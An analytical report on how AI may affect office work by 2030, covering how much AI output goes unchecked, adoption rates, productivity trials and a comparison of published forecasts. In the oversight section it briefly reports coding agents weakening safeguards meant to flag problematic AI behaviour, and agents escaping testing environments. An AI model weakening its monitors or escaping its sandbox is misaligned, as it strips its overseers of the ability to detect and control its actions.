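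The survey suggests that economists disagree much more about AI's adoption and its consequences than about its progress, though Tawil treats progress and adoption as one dispute. Karger and colleagues found that differences between economists who assume the same pace of AI progress account for 40 percent of the spread in forecasts of participation in 2050, while differences over the pace itself account for 0.2 percent. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree about AI and not about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different AI when reading the same description, which would make disagreement about technology look like disagreement about economics.

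Those alarmed about AI argue that it differs from earlier machines, which took decades to improve, affected particular sectors and left people obvious work to do alongside them. They say AI is improving within a few years across many fields at once, and may learn new tasks before displaced workers can. Tawil cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test of realistic professional tasks. On 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. However, each task in the test has a clear brief and a defined final product, while much office work consists of working out what needs to be done.

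Those who expect slow change have a strong argument about reliability. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief and six to check one written by AI, so AI saves her four hours. If the AI's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, she still has to check everything, so she saves little more time. Better AI may therefore have little effect for years. But once clients accept unchecked briefs, the saving jumps from four hours to ten, so by the same reasoning, change could come suddenly after a long delay.

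Claims about what AI can't do are a weaker part of the patient case because they go out of date quickly. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects that take people several days. The best AI matched human work on it only 4 percent of the time in March 2026, but that is weak evidence about AI in 2030.

Optimistic economists expect that as AI makes work cheaper, more of it will be done, and that the tasks AI does badly will become more valuable. Their best evidence comes from firms that grew after automating, such as Finnish companies that adopted new industrial machinery between 1994 and 2018. These companies increased employment by 23 percent, because they used the machinery to make new products instead of cutting staff. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, so it does not show that total employment rose. Industrial machines also needed operators,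 which AI agents may not. Autor, who thinks AI could restore middle-class jobs if people use it well, describes his case as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

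## How much work AI does without human oversight

Whether AI replaces office workers or assists them depends largely on how much of its work people still have to read, correct and approve. The published cases describe this in very different ways. Korinek and colleagues use an automation share of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, depending on the scenario. Richmond's analysis for OpenAI classifies each occupation by whether a person is still central to the work. Citrini's memo describes autonomy as a series of events, such as AI agents starting to shop on people's behalf in early 2027, but does not specify how much of the agents' work a person checks.

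A yes-or-no answer to whether humans are central to the work doesn't show how much labour they do. A lawyer who spends an hour on a contract and one who spends five minutes approving an AI's version are both central to the work, but the second does a twelfth of the labour. A number between 0 and 1 can show that difference, provided everyone uses the same rule for counting AI work that humans check.

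### How to count a task that someone checks

Korinek and colleagues use two measures of how much work AI does without human oversight. For the scenarios, they start from records of how people use Claude. About half of the use on Claude.ai, the chat product, looked like delegation, where the user hands Claude a task to carry out. The share was about three quarters on the programming interface, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software.

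In the survey of the public, a task counts as half automated if AI does most of it and a person checks the result. A respondent who expects AI to do two of the survey's five tasks alone, to do two with a worker checking, and only to help with the fifth scores 3 out of 5, or 0.6. The score excludes any task that the respondent expects people to do without AI.

The median score was 0.47, but that could describe two quite different workplaces. In one, AI does nearly everything and a person checks all of it. In the other, AI does about half of the tasks without anyone checking and only helps with the rest. The first workplace keeps many more people involved.

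The survey coding also counts checking twice, because the question about time savings already told respondents to include the time spent checking and fixing. For example, a respondent might expect a person to check everything and the work to take a quarter of the old time, including checking. If the model treated this as assistance, the lower price would double demand for the work, and people would keep half of their hours. The survey coding instead treats the work as half automated, which leaves them with a quarter. The survey results therefore probably overstate how many hours people lose on checked work.

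### What checking costs

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. If AI does it and a person spends 15 minutes checking the result, 25 percent of the labour remains. That is the best case, in which the AI never fails. If the person has to redo every failed attempt from scratch, then

human minutes per task = 15 + 60 × error rate

| Error rate | Human minutes per task | Labour remaining |
|---|---|---|
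| 0% | 15 | 25% |
| 10% | 21 | 35% |
| 25% | 30 | 50% |
| 50% | 45 | 75% |
| 75% | 60 | 100% |

If a task takes a person an hour and checking the AI's output takes 15 minutes, the AI saves no time when 75 percent of its outputs have to be redone from scratch. Most mistakes take less effort to fix. If a correction takes 20 minutes, an error rate of 50 percent leaves 25 minutes of human work, or 42 percent of the original labour.

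As with the lawyer's brief in the previous section, ending human checks saves more time than eliminating errors. Here it saves 15 minutes per task, while cutting the error rate from 10 percent to zero saves six. Whether a firm can stop checking depends on how long an undetected error takes to fix. If a mistake takes six hours to put right once a client has found it, skipping the check saves time only when the error rate is below 5 percent. If it takes 50 hours, the rate must be below about half a percent. If mistakes are quick to fix later, checking may never be worthwhile. Two firms with the same AI could therefore have very different automation shares.

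One AI system can also check another's work. If the first makes errors in 10 percent of tasks and the second catches four fifths of them, errors remain in 2 percent of tasks. That is low enough to skip the human check in the six-hour example but not in the 50-hour one. This works only if the two systems don't make the same mistakes and the automatic checks stay in place. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

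Human checking also takes the most effort where the work is hardest. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory said Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it. It can put together an overview of research in minutes, but the overview's value depends on the user's ability to judge it.

### Tasks that AI finishes unaided

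OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides the most direct measurements of unaided AI work. They cover tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. EconoTimes reports the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
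| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The possible effect of the rise since March can be estimated with the checking formula. If checking takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, and the researcher redoes every task the agent didn't finish alone, using the agent at a 23 percent success rate takes slightly longer than doing the work without it. At 46 percent, it saves about a fifth of the researcher's time. The real savings are probably larger, since a task counts as a failure here even if the agent needed only one hint.

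Progress at this rate would make a high automation share plausible for this kind of work. The odds of unaided success on the shorter tasks nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.3:1 in March to 0.85:1 in October. If the odds kept growing that fast, they would reach 9:1, or a 90 percent success rate, in early 2028. Success on the longer tasks would reach 90 percent at about the same time.

Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so agents could appear to improve because people had learned what to give them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find fast progress in tests of public models at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They say that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

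People still step in often on longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The headline of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI's researchers are expert users with the newest agents and very large budgets, so an ordinary office would probably see lower rates of success without human help from the same systems.

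Tests of paid work outside AI companies are older, and their results are mixed. In the two tests that Tawil cites, AI matched or beat professionals on 83 percent of GDPval's tasks but on only 4 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of work and redid everything that fell short, the GDPval tasks would still require 42 percent of the original labour, and the freelance projects would take longer than they would without AI. Both results date from about March 2026, and newer models have probably improved on them.

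### When people can't read everything

Anthropic has studied its own staff, who use agents more than almost any other workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees worked with interactively were running six hours for every hour worked by a person. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. So employees build tools that summarise what agents are doing, and monitor the process instead of each result.

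Human attention therefore limits how much the agents can do. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites another finding from the same study, that in an interactive session the agent is idle 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to reply. If people answered at once, the session would take a fifth as long. Companies have a strong incentive to remove that wait by letting agents decide more for themselves or having each person supervise several.

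People are already giving AI agents longer tasks and running several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

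Reading all of AI's output also becomes harder as its volume grows. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. If reading it all had taken an hour a week in November, it would have taken 13 hours in June. Some of the output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but these employees are surely reading a smaller share than before.

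### What the Economic Index measures

The figures of one half and three quarters come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. Anthropic distinguishes between collaborating with Claude, which it calls augmenting, and delegating to it, which it calls automating. Anthropic last updated the index's web page in June 2026, but Korinek and colleagues took their shares from the September 2025 report. Those shares were a year old when the model came out, and during that year Codex users began delegating much larger tasks, so the true share in mid-2026 may well have been higher than 0.5.

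There is a stronger reason to think these figures overstate the work AI does without people. The index records how people ask for work, not what they do with the answer. If a manager asks Claude for a complete report and then spends an hour correcting it, the index counts the task as delegated. Similarly, a company's software may send thousands of requests through the programming interface, but an employee may approve every reply before a customer sees it.

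Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) reports that 93 percent of Claude conversations in Anthropic's June report produced useful outcomes. That figure doesn't show how much work Claude did without human oversight, because a first draft can be useful even if someone has to read it before it goes to a client.

The index also covers only the tasks that people bring to Claude, and they presumably start with those that are easiest to hand over. A better measure would compare the human time spent on a finished piece of work before and after a firm adopts AI, including time spent on instructions, checking and corrections. Few firms record this time, which may be why the model relies on conversation records.

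### Who answers for the work

Someone remains responsible for delegated work. An accountant who signs a tax return answers for it whether she, a trainee or an AI prepared it. People and companies are also responsible for how AI agents behave. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, and that the state wants a court to order safeguards.

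OpenAI argues that even in the occupations at highest risk, employers must manage errors and regulatory risks before they can automate, and must work out whether AI is cheaper than staff. In the professions, clients and institutions still want a person to judge unusual cases and take responsibility for decisions. An Anthropic study described in City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet* similarly found that legal constraints, technical integration and the need for human oversight could keep actual use of AI behind its capabilities for years.

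These obstacles protect different amounts of work. Liability requires someone to answer for the result, but it doesn't require them to spend long on it. Suppose ten accountants each spend an hour on a return, and AI then prepares the returns while accountants still check and sign every one. If checking and signing takes 15 minutes per return, the same volume of work needs two and a half accountants. If it takes three minutes, it needs half of one accountant's time.

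Licensing similarly limits who may sign, which protects licensed people from unlicensed competitors, but it rarely sets how long they must spend on the work. Clients' wishes can protect more hours, because someone who hires a counsellor or a tutor is often paying for that professional's time, but a client who only wants a correct tax return may not care who prepared it.

How long a careful person spends reviewing AI work before signing it off depends on the consequences of a mistake. If courts and insurers treated a three-minute review as negligence, reviews would stay long even if the AI were very good. If AI suppliers accepted liability for mistakes, firms could drop many of the checks. Legal rules could matter as much as the AI's error rate, but neither Korinek and colleagues nor OpenAI includes them as a separate input.

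Oversight also needs people who can recognise mistakes, and many of them learned to do so in junior jobs. Dominguez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent over roughly the period in which agents spread through the company. In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, one engineer says junior colleagues now ask them questions less often because they ask Claude first. If other employers also shift hiring away from junior staff, there may be fewer qualified reviewers in ten years, though a shortage is unlikely to appear by 2030.

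### What a share of 0.9 would require by 2030

In Anthropic's model, work that AI does outright needs no human time, and assisted work takes less time the larger the productivity gain. The table converts the automation share into human time for a task that used to take an hour, averaged over all the work done with AI.

| 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
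| Human minutes per 60-minute task | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| Share of all work that AI does alone | 2% | 9% | 27% |

People would have time for a 15-minute check on every task in the modest scenario, but not in the other two. In the extreme scenario, they could check fewer than one task in five this way, and would have no time left to correct anything. A share of 0.9 therefore requires most AI output to reach customers or colleagues without anyone reading it first.

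The work that AI does alone would also have to grow very quickly. Korinek and colleagues put all work done with AI at 1.4 percent of the economy's total in mid-2026. Even if nine tenths of that already needed no person, the work AI does alone would have to grow about twentyfold by the start of 2030.

No mix of the model's starting use patterns gives a delegated share of 0.9, because even on the programming interface only about three quarters of use looked like delegation. If a fifth of AI's work in 2030 were still like today's chat use, with half of it delegated, reaching 0.9 would require all the rest to run without people.

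An automation share of 0.9 would be much easier to reach if firms used AI for only a few tasks. A firm that gave agents only jobs like watching training runs would already be close to 0.8 on OpenAI's figures. If it split the work evenly between those jobs and the hardest coding, its share would be 0.52. As firms extend AI to more difficult work, the share should fall unless AI improves fast enough to compensate. Korinek and colleagues hold the share constant while work done with AI rises from 1.4 to 30 percent of the total, so their extreme scenario assumes that AI's reliability keeps pace with its spread into harder work.

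Firms would have to reorganise too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved rebuilding roles and workplaces around AI. Fortune (2026) quotes McCrory's finding that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's database. To automate a whole process, firms usually have to find someone else to do the parts that AI can't.

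By 2030, a share of 0.9 seems possible in software and routine office processing, where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. Averaging 0.9 across nearly half of all cognitive work, including law, medicine and finance, would require clients, insurers and regulators to accept unread AI work within about three years. AI's abilities may improve that fast, but there is little sign so far that the rules will change as quickly.

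## How fast firms adopt AI and how much it speeds up work

AI displaces office workers only at firms that use it, and only in the work those firms give it, however reliable it becomes. Korinek and colleagues set the adoption share (d) at 0.10 for mid-2026, well below the share of American firms that use AI.

### From firms that use AI to work done with AI

The Census Bureau tracks firms' use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports the results. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, rising to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. The new wording caused that jump, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates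 how fast AI spread that winter.

The 18 percent figure is the share of firms that use AI, with a two-person bakery counted the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, also weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share to 32 percent because large firms are more likely to use AI. But the weighted figure includes every employee of a firm that uses AI, so if only a bank's marketing team uses it, the tellers are counted too.

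Most of these firms also use AI narrowly. Of those that had adopted it, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used AI in their own tasks, 65 percent limited it to three or fewer kinds of task.

Korinek and colleagues chose 0.10 to allow for this narrow use but did not calculate it from these figures. If 32 percent of employees work at firms that use AI, 0.10 implies that those employees use it for a little under a third of the work it could be used for.

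*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. At the model's starting values, AI does about 2 percent of cognitive work, or a little under an hour's worth in a 40-hour week. This rough comparison suggests that 0.10 is reasonable, though perhaps slightly low.

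The starting value may also be slightly out of date, because the model uses it for mid-2026 but the survey figures behind it come from the turn of the year. Just over 21 percent of firms used AI by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed (2026). Reducing that figure in the same proportion would give a starting value of about 0.12.

| Who is counted | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
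| US firms | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US firms | 21 Sept to 4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Autumn 2026 | 40.7% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | about 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Respondents to a McKinsey survey | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

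*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026) gives the latest overall Census figure, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives the figure for large firms. The figure for individuals comes from a separate population survey, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares with the Census data. The share of individuals using AI is far above the share of firms, partly because most people work for large firms and partly because some use AI at work before their employer has formally adopted it.

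The highest estimates of AI adoption come from the least representative samples. Ramp processes payments for businesses and counts those that paid for an AI product each month. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

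### The pace each scenario needs

Adoption speeds on the model's S-shaped curve are easiest to compare using odds. The odds are the share of work within AI's reach that people do with AI, divided by the share they do without it, and they grow by the same percentage every year. In mid-2026, people do 10% of this work with AI and 90% without it, so the odds are 1 to 9.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
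|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the odds | 26% | 67% | 110% |
| Adoption share, mid-2027 | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Adoption share, mid-2028 | 15% | 24% | 33% |
| Adoption share, start of 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Date when the share passes half | End of 2035 | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2029 |

The Census share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent less than eleven months later. The odds that a firm uses AI therefore grew at about 66 percent a year, almost exactly the rate the substantial scenario (middle column) requires.

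The adoption share also depends on how much of their work these firms do with AI. If the employment-weighted share keeps growing at the same speed, it would rise from about 38 percent in mid-2026 to about 78 percent at the start of 2030. An adoption share of 0.10 in mid-2026 would then mean that people at those firms use AI for about a quarter of the work within its reach. By 2030 that fraction would still be about a quarter in the modest scenario, but about half in the substantial scenario and three quarters in the extreme one.

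On this arithmetic, more firms starting to use AI would be enough for the modest scenario. The other two scenarios would require firms that already use AI to give it much more of their work.

High adoption is harder to reach when the share of work AI can do is growing, because nobody is yet using AI for the tasks it has just become able to do. In the extreme scenario, that share grows from 14 to 50 percent of all work, and people do 30 percent of all work with AI by 2030. Even if they used AI for all of the original 14 percent, they would also have to use it for 44 percent of the tasks it had become able to do in the previous three and a half years.

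### Hybrid corn, electric motors and computers

Korinek and colleagues say their 2030 values may reflect how much more slowly past technologies spread than chatbots. They cite Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn and Paul David's 1990 article on electric motors. The table gives rough estimates of how long each technology would take to go from a 10 to a 90 percent share at the pace of the period shown. The shares are of different things (farmland, factory power, workers and firms), so only large differences between technologies are meaningful.

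| Technology or scenario | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, from the mid-1930s | 4 |
| *Extreme scenario* | 6 |
| *Substantial scenario* | 9 |
| US firms using AI, pace since November 2025 | 9 |
| Hybrid corn in the whole United States | 18 |
| *Modest scenario* | 19 |
| Electric motors in US factories, pace of 1899–1919 | 29 |
| Computers at work in the US, pace of 1984–93 | 40 |

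Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn even faster than firms adopt AI in the extreme scenario. They had to change little besides the seed, and the extra yield was large. Farmers in the South adopted it later and more slowly, and Griliches explained much of the difference by how profitable hybrid corn was for farmers and seed companies.

Factories were much slower to adopt electric motors. In 1899, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and twenty years later they supplied a little over half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant a new building.

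Workers can start using a chatbot to draft letters without new equipment, and they sometimes don't wait for their employer's permission. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and three years later about 41 percent of people in the survey Allen cites used generative AI for work. Computers reached a similar share of American workers around 1990, nine years after IBM released its first personal computer.

Handing a whole process to AI takes more reorganization than helping workers with their own tasks, because managers have to redesign jobs, connect the AI to company systems and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The Census paper found that firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on it were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After accounting for these two factors, it found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and job cuts. Only 2 percent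 of firms reported any AI-related decrease in employment.

AI could still spread through whole processes faster than electricity did. Firms rent it by the month, so they don't have to wait for old machinery to wear out, and AI agents can do some of the programming needed to connect it to existing systems. But adoption could also be slow, because redesigning a process requires agreement from managers, staff, customers and regulators, which better software doesn't speed up.

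Firms' own plans are a fair guide to their AI use over the next six months, but they don't cover 2030. In 2023 firms were too optimistic, expecting the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months when it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent expected this when surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026, slightly below the 24.6 percent the bureau found in the autumn.

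### What trials of AI at work have found

The productivity gain (a) barely changes the number of office jobs lost in Anthropic's model, but it largely determines how much richer the economy gets and whether wages rise. The gain has to account for all the time a person spends on the task, including checks and corrections. For example, a gain of 0.30 shortens a 90-minute task to 67 minutes.

The best evidence comes from studies that compare similar people or tasks with and without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) lists results from several well-known studies, and the table gives these results as logarithms.

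| Who took part | Result with AI | Gain in logs |
|---|---|---|
| 95 programmers writing the same small web server | 56% less time | 0.82 |
| About 450 professionals doing short writing tasks | 40% less time | 0.51 |
| Nearly 5,000 software developers at three companies | 26% more tasks completed | 0.23 |
| About 5,000 customer support agents at one company | 14% more issues resolved per hour | 0.13 |
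| 16 experienced developers working on their own projects | 19% more time | −0.17 |

The average is 0.30, the starting value in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. Averaging such different studies is crude, but the rows show larger gains on short, self-contained tasks that researchers designed than in people's ordinary jobs. In the customer support study, new and less skilled agents gained much more than the average, while the best agents gained little.

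METR ran the study that found a slowdown, among developers who maintained open-source software. The developers listed tasks they meant to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers didn't notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much AI helped by 40 percentage points.

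METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals ran from a clear speedup to a 9 percent slowdown, so AI may not have sped up either group.

METR now considers the trial's data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

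The missing tasks are mostly those where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger than 4 to 18 percent, but we can't tell from the trial how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately generous assumptions, and still estimated a speedup of only about 20 percent.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. In natural logarithms, that is 1.1 for speed and 0.34 to 0.69 for value.

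METR suggests that the gap arises because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. She would never have spent a week on it, so she hasn't gained a week's worth of work. Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

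Korinek and colleagues' starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 are therefore high compared with the trial results. A review cited in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most estimates at 15 to 50 percent, or 0.14 to 0.41 in logarithms if those are increases in output. The higher starting values are based partly on data from frontier firms, including a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and self-reports have been the least reliable evidence. But most of the trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far better. A range of 0.30 to 0.45 seems a fair guess for the average across all the work people do with AI in 2026.

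### Why conversation records give a gain four times as large

Anthropic estimated a gain of about 1.6, the natural logarithm of a fivefold speedup, from 100,000 Claude conversations. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the person had taken with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80 percent.

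Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are rough but somewhat informative. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, and they correlated with the actual times almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (0.44 against 0.50).

A bigger problem is that the records omit any work done after the conversation ends. An 80 percent saving cuts the 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the person then spent another 42 minutes checking the result, correcting it and making it usable, the task would take an hour and the gain would be 0.41. Those 42 minutes would account for the entire gap between the two kinds of evidence.

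People also choose to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well, and some they would never have done by hand. In one example from the records, Claude estimated that developing a curriculum would take 4.5 hours without AI, and the user finished in 11 minutes. A teacher without AI might instead have adapted last year's curriculum in an hour. In METR's trials, by contrast, developers chose the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

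Korinek and colleagues start the gain at about a quarter of the 1.6. In the extreme scenario, it rises to half of the 1.6 by 2030. That would be plausible if most of the missing time went on checking and correcting and people did much less of both, so the extreme values for the gain and the automation share go together.

The choice of gain strongly affects national estimates. Anthropic calculated that if everyone adopted its late-2025 models over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly doubling the recent rate. With a gain of 0.40 instead of 1.6, the same calculation gives about 0.45 extra points a year.

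### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Research is a useful test because scientists were early and heavy users of AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Saving seven hours out of 40 is a gain of about 0.19 across the whole job, which is large for tools scientists have used for only a few years. But the estimate is self-reported, and several authors work for Google, which sells AI tools to scientists.

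Saving time did not always mean finishing more research. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI helps much less with experiments than with analysis, coding and writing, as *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) also reports. Respondents also spent substantial time verifying AI's output.

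Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 15 but the laboratory can test only eight, it publishes no more results than before. It may still gain something by choosing the best eight from 15 ideas instead of ten. To gain more, it would have to run more experiments, which requires more equipment and technicians as well as better software.

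### From faster tasks to a firm's output

Speeding up one task speeds up a whole job by less, because the task is only part of the job. Claude estimated for Anthropic that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI made that work five times as fast, cutting the time it takes by 80 percent, and changed nothing else, a 40-hour week's work would take about 33 hours. A programmer who used the spare hours as productively as the rest would get about 23 percent more done.

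Demirer and colleagues tracked this loss across the stages of software production. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared how their activity changed.

| What developers produced after adopting all the AI tools | Increase |
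|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | +30% |

This was not a randomised trial, and people who adopt AI tools may differ from those who don't. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this problem by matching the two groups on past activity and checking that they had followed similar trends beforehand.

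Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at each stage is 0.25, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. Suppose, for example, that a product depends equally on writing and reviewing code, with that elasticity. If developers write 2.8 times as much code but review the same amount, output rises by 24 percent. If they could write unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 percent.

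Some of the gain disappears after release. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps in Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store has risen sharply, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users take time to find good ones. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which already has users waiting for it, so more of the gain may remain there.

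Most firms use AI so little that even a good tool would hardly affect their results. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for 1.5 hours a week. If it made them 1.5 times as fast during that time, it would save them 45 minutes, about 2 percent of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, as one would expect from so small a saving.

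Executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The productivity gain is close to Anthropic's modest scenario, in which GDP is 1.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030. Executives know their own firms well, but they may be no better than anyone else at guessing how much AI will improve.

### What national productivity figures show so far

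When Anthropic published its estimates in November 2025, after three years of chatbots, US labour productivity had grown by an average of 1.8 percent a year since 2019, a little below its average of 2.1 percent since 1947.

With the model's inputs for mid-2026, AI has raised total factor productivity by a total of 0.25 to 0.38 percent since 2024. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 points a year, and ordinary growth varies by much more than that, so little of the effect should be visible by then. David found a similar delay with the electric motor, which did little for productivity growth in manufacturing until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

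The national figures so far are therefore weak evidence for any of the three scenarios. By the approximate formula, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth between mid-2026 and mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 0.3 in the substantial one and 1.1 in the extreme one. Only the last would probably stand out, and a recession or a later revision to the statistics could hide even that.

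## How to judge a model whose results depend on its inputs

Korinek and colleagues give three unemployment rates for 2030. Citrini Research describes a crash, OpenAI and BCG count jobs, and Acemoglu calculates a productivity gain. The table shows how each treated the steps between AI and the result.

| | Anthropic | Citrini | UK government | OpenAI | BCG | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
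| Work AI does alone | 50, 75 or 90 percent of its work | Grows over time, no figure | Part of a displacement score | Is a person central, yes or no | Replaces or helps, role by role | Not separated from assistance |
| Adoption | 20, 40 or 60 percent of work within reach | Fast, no figure | Score from 1 to 5 | Left out | Full use of what AI can do | Only where AI pays off |
| Gain | Work 26, 36 or 55 percent cheaper | No figure | No figure | 10 percent in every occupation | Not used | Average cost saving per task |
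| New work for people | 0.5, 0.25 or 0 tasks per task automated | No figure | Part of the displacement score | Left out | Expected but not counted | Not in the formula |
| Finding a new job | Monthly simulation | No figure | Half succeed in the two harshest scenarios | Left out | Left out | Not in the formula |
| Spending | Never falls short | Falls and causes more layoffs | Weak in one scenario, strong in another | Extra demand, service by service | Extra demand in some roles | Not in the formula |
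| Result | Unemployment of 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9 percent in 2030 | Unemployment of 10.2 percent in June 2028 | From few losses to unemployment above recession levels | 18 percent of jobs at higher risk | 10–15 percent of jobs lost | Productivity up at most 0.66 percent in ten years |

Five questions help in judging such a model. Did the authors measure its inputs or choose them? Did they vary the inputs together? Which results follow from its structure, whatever the inputs? Are the quantities it implies possible? Can data show which scenario is closest to the truth?

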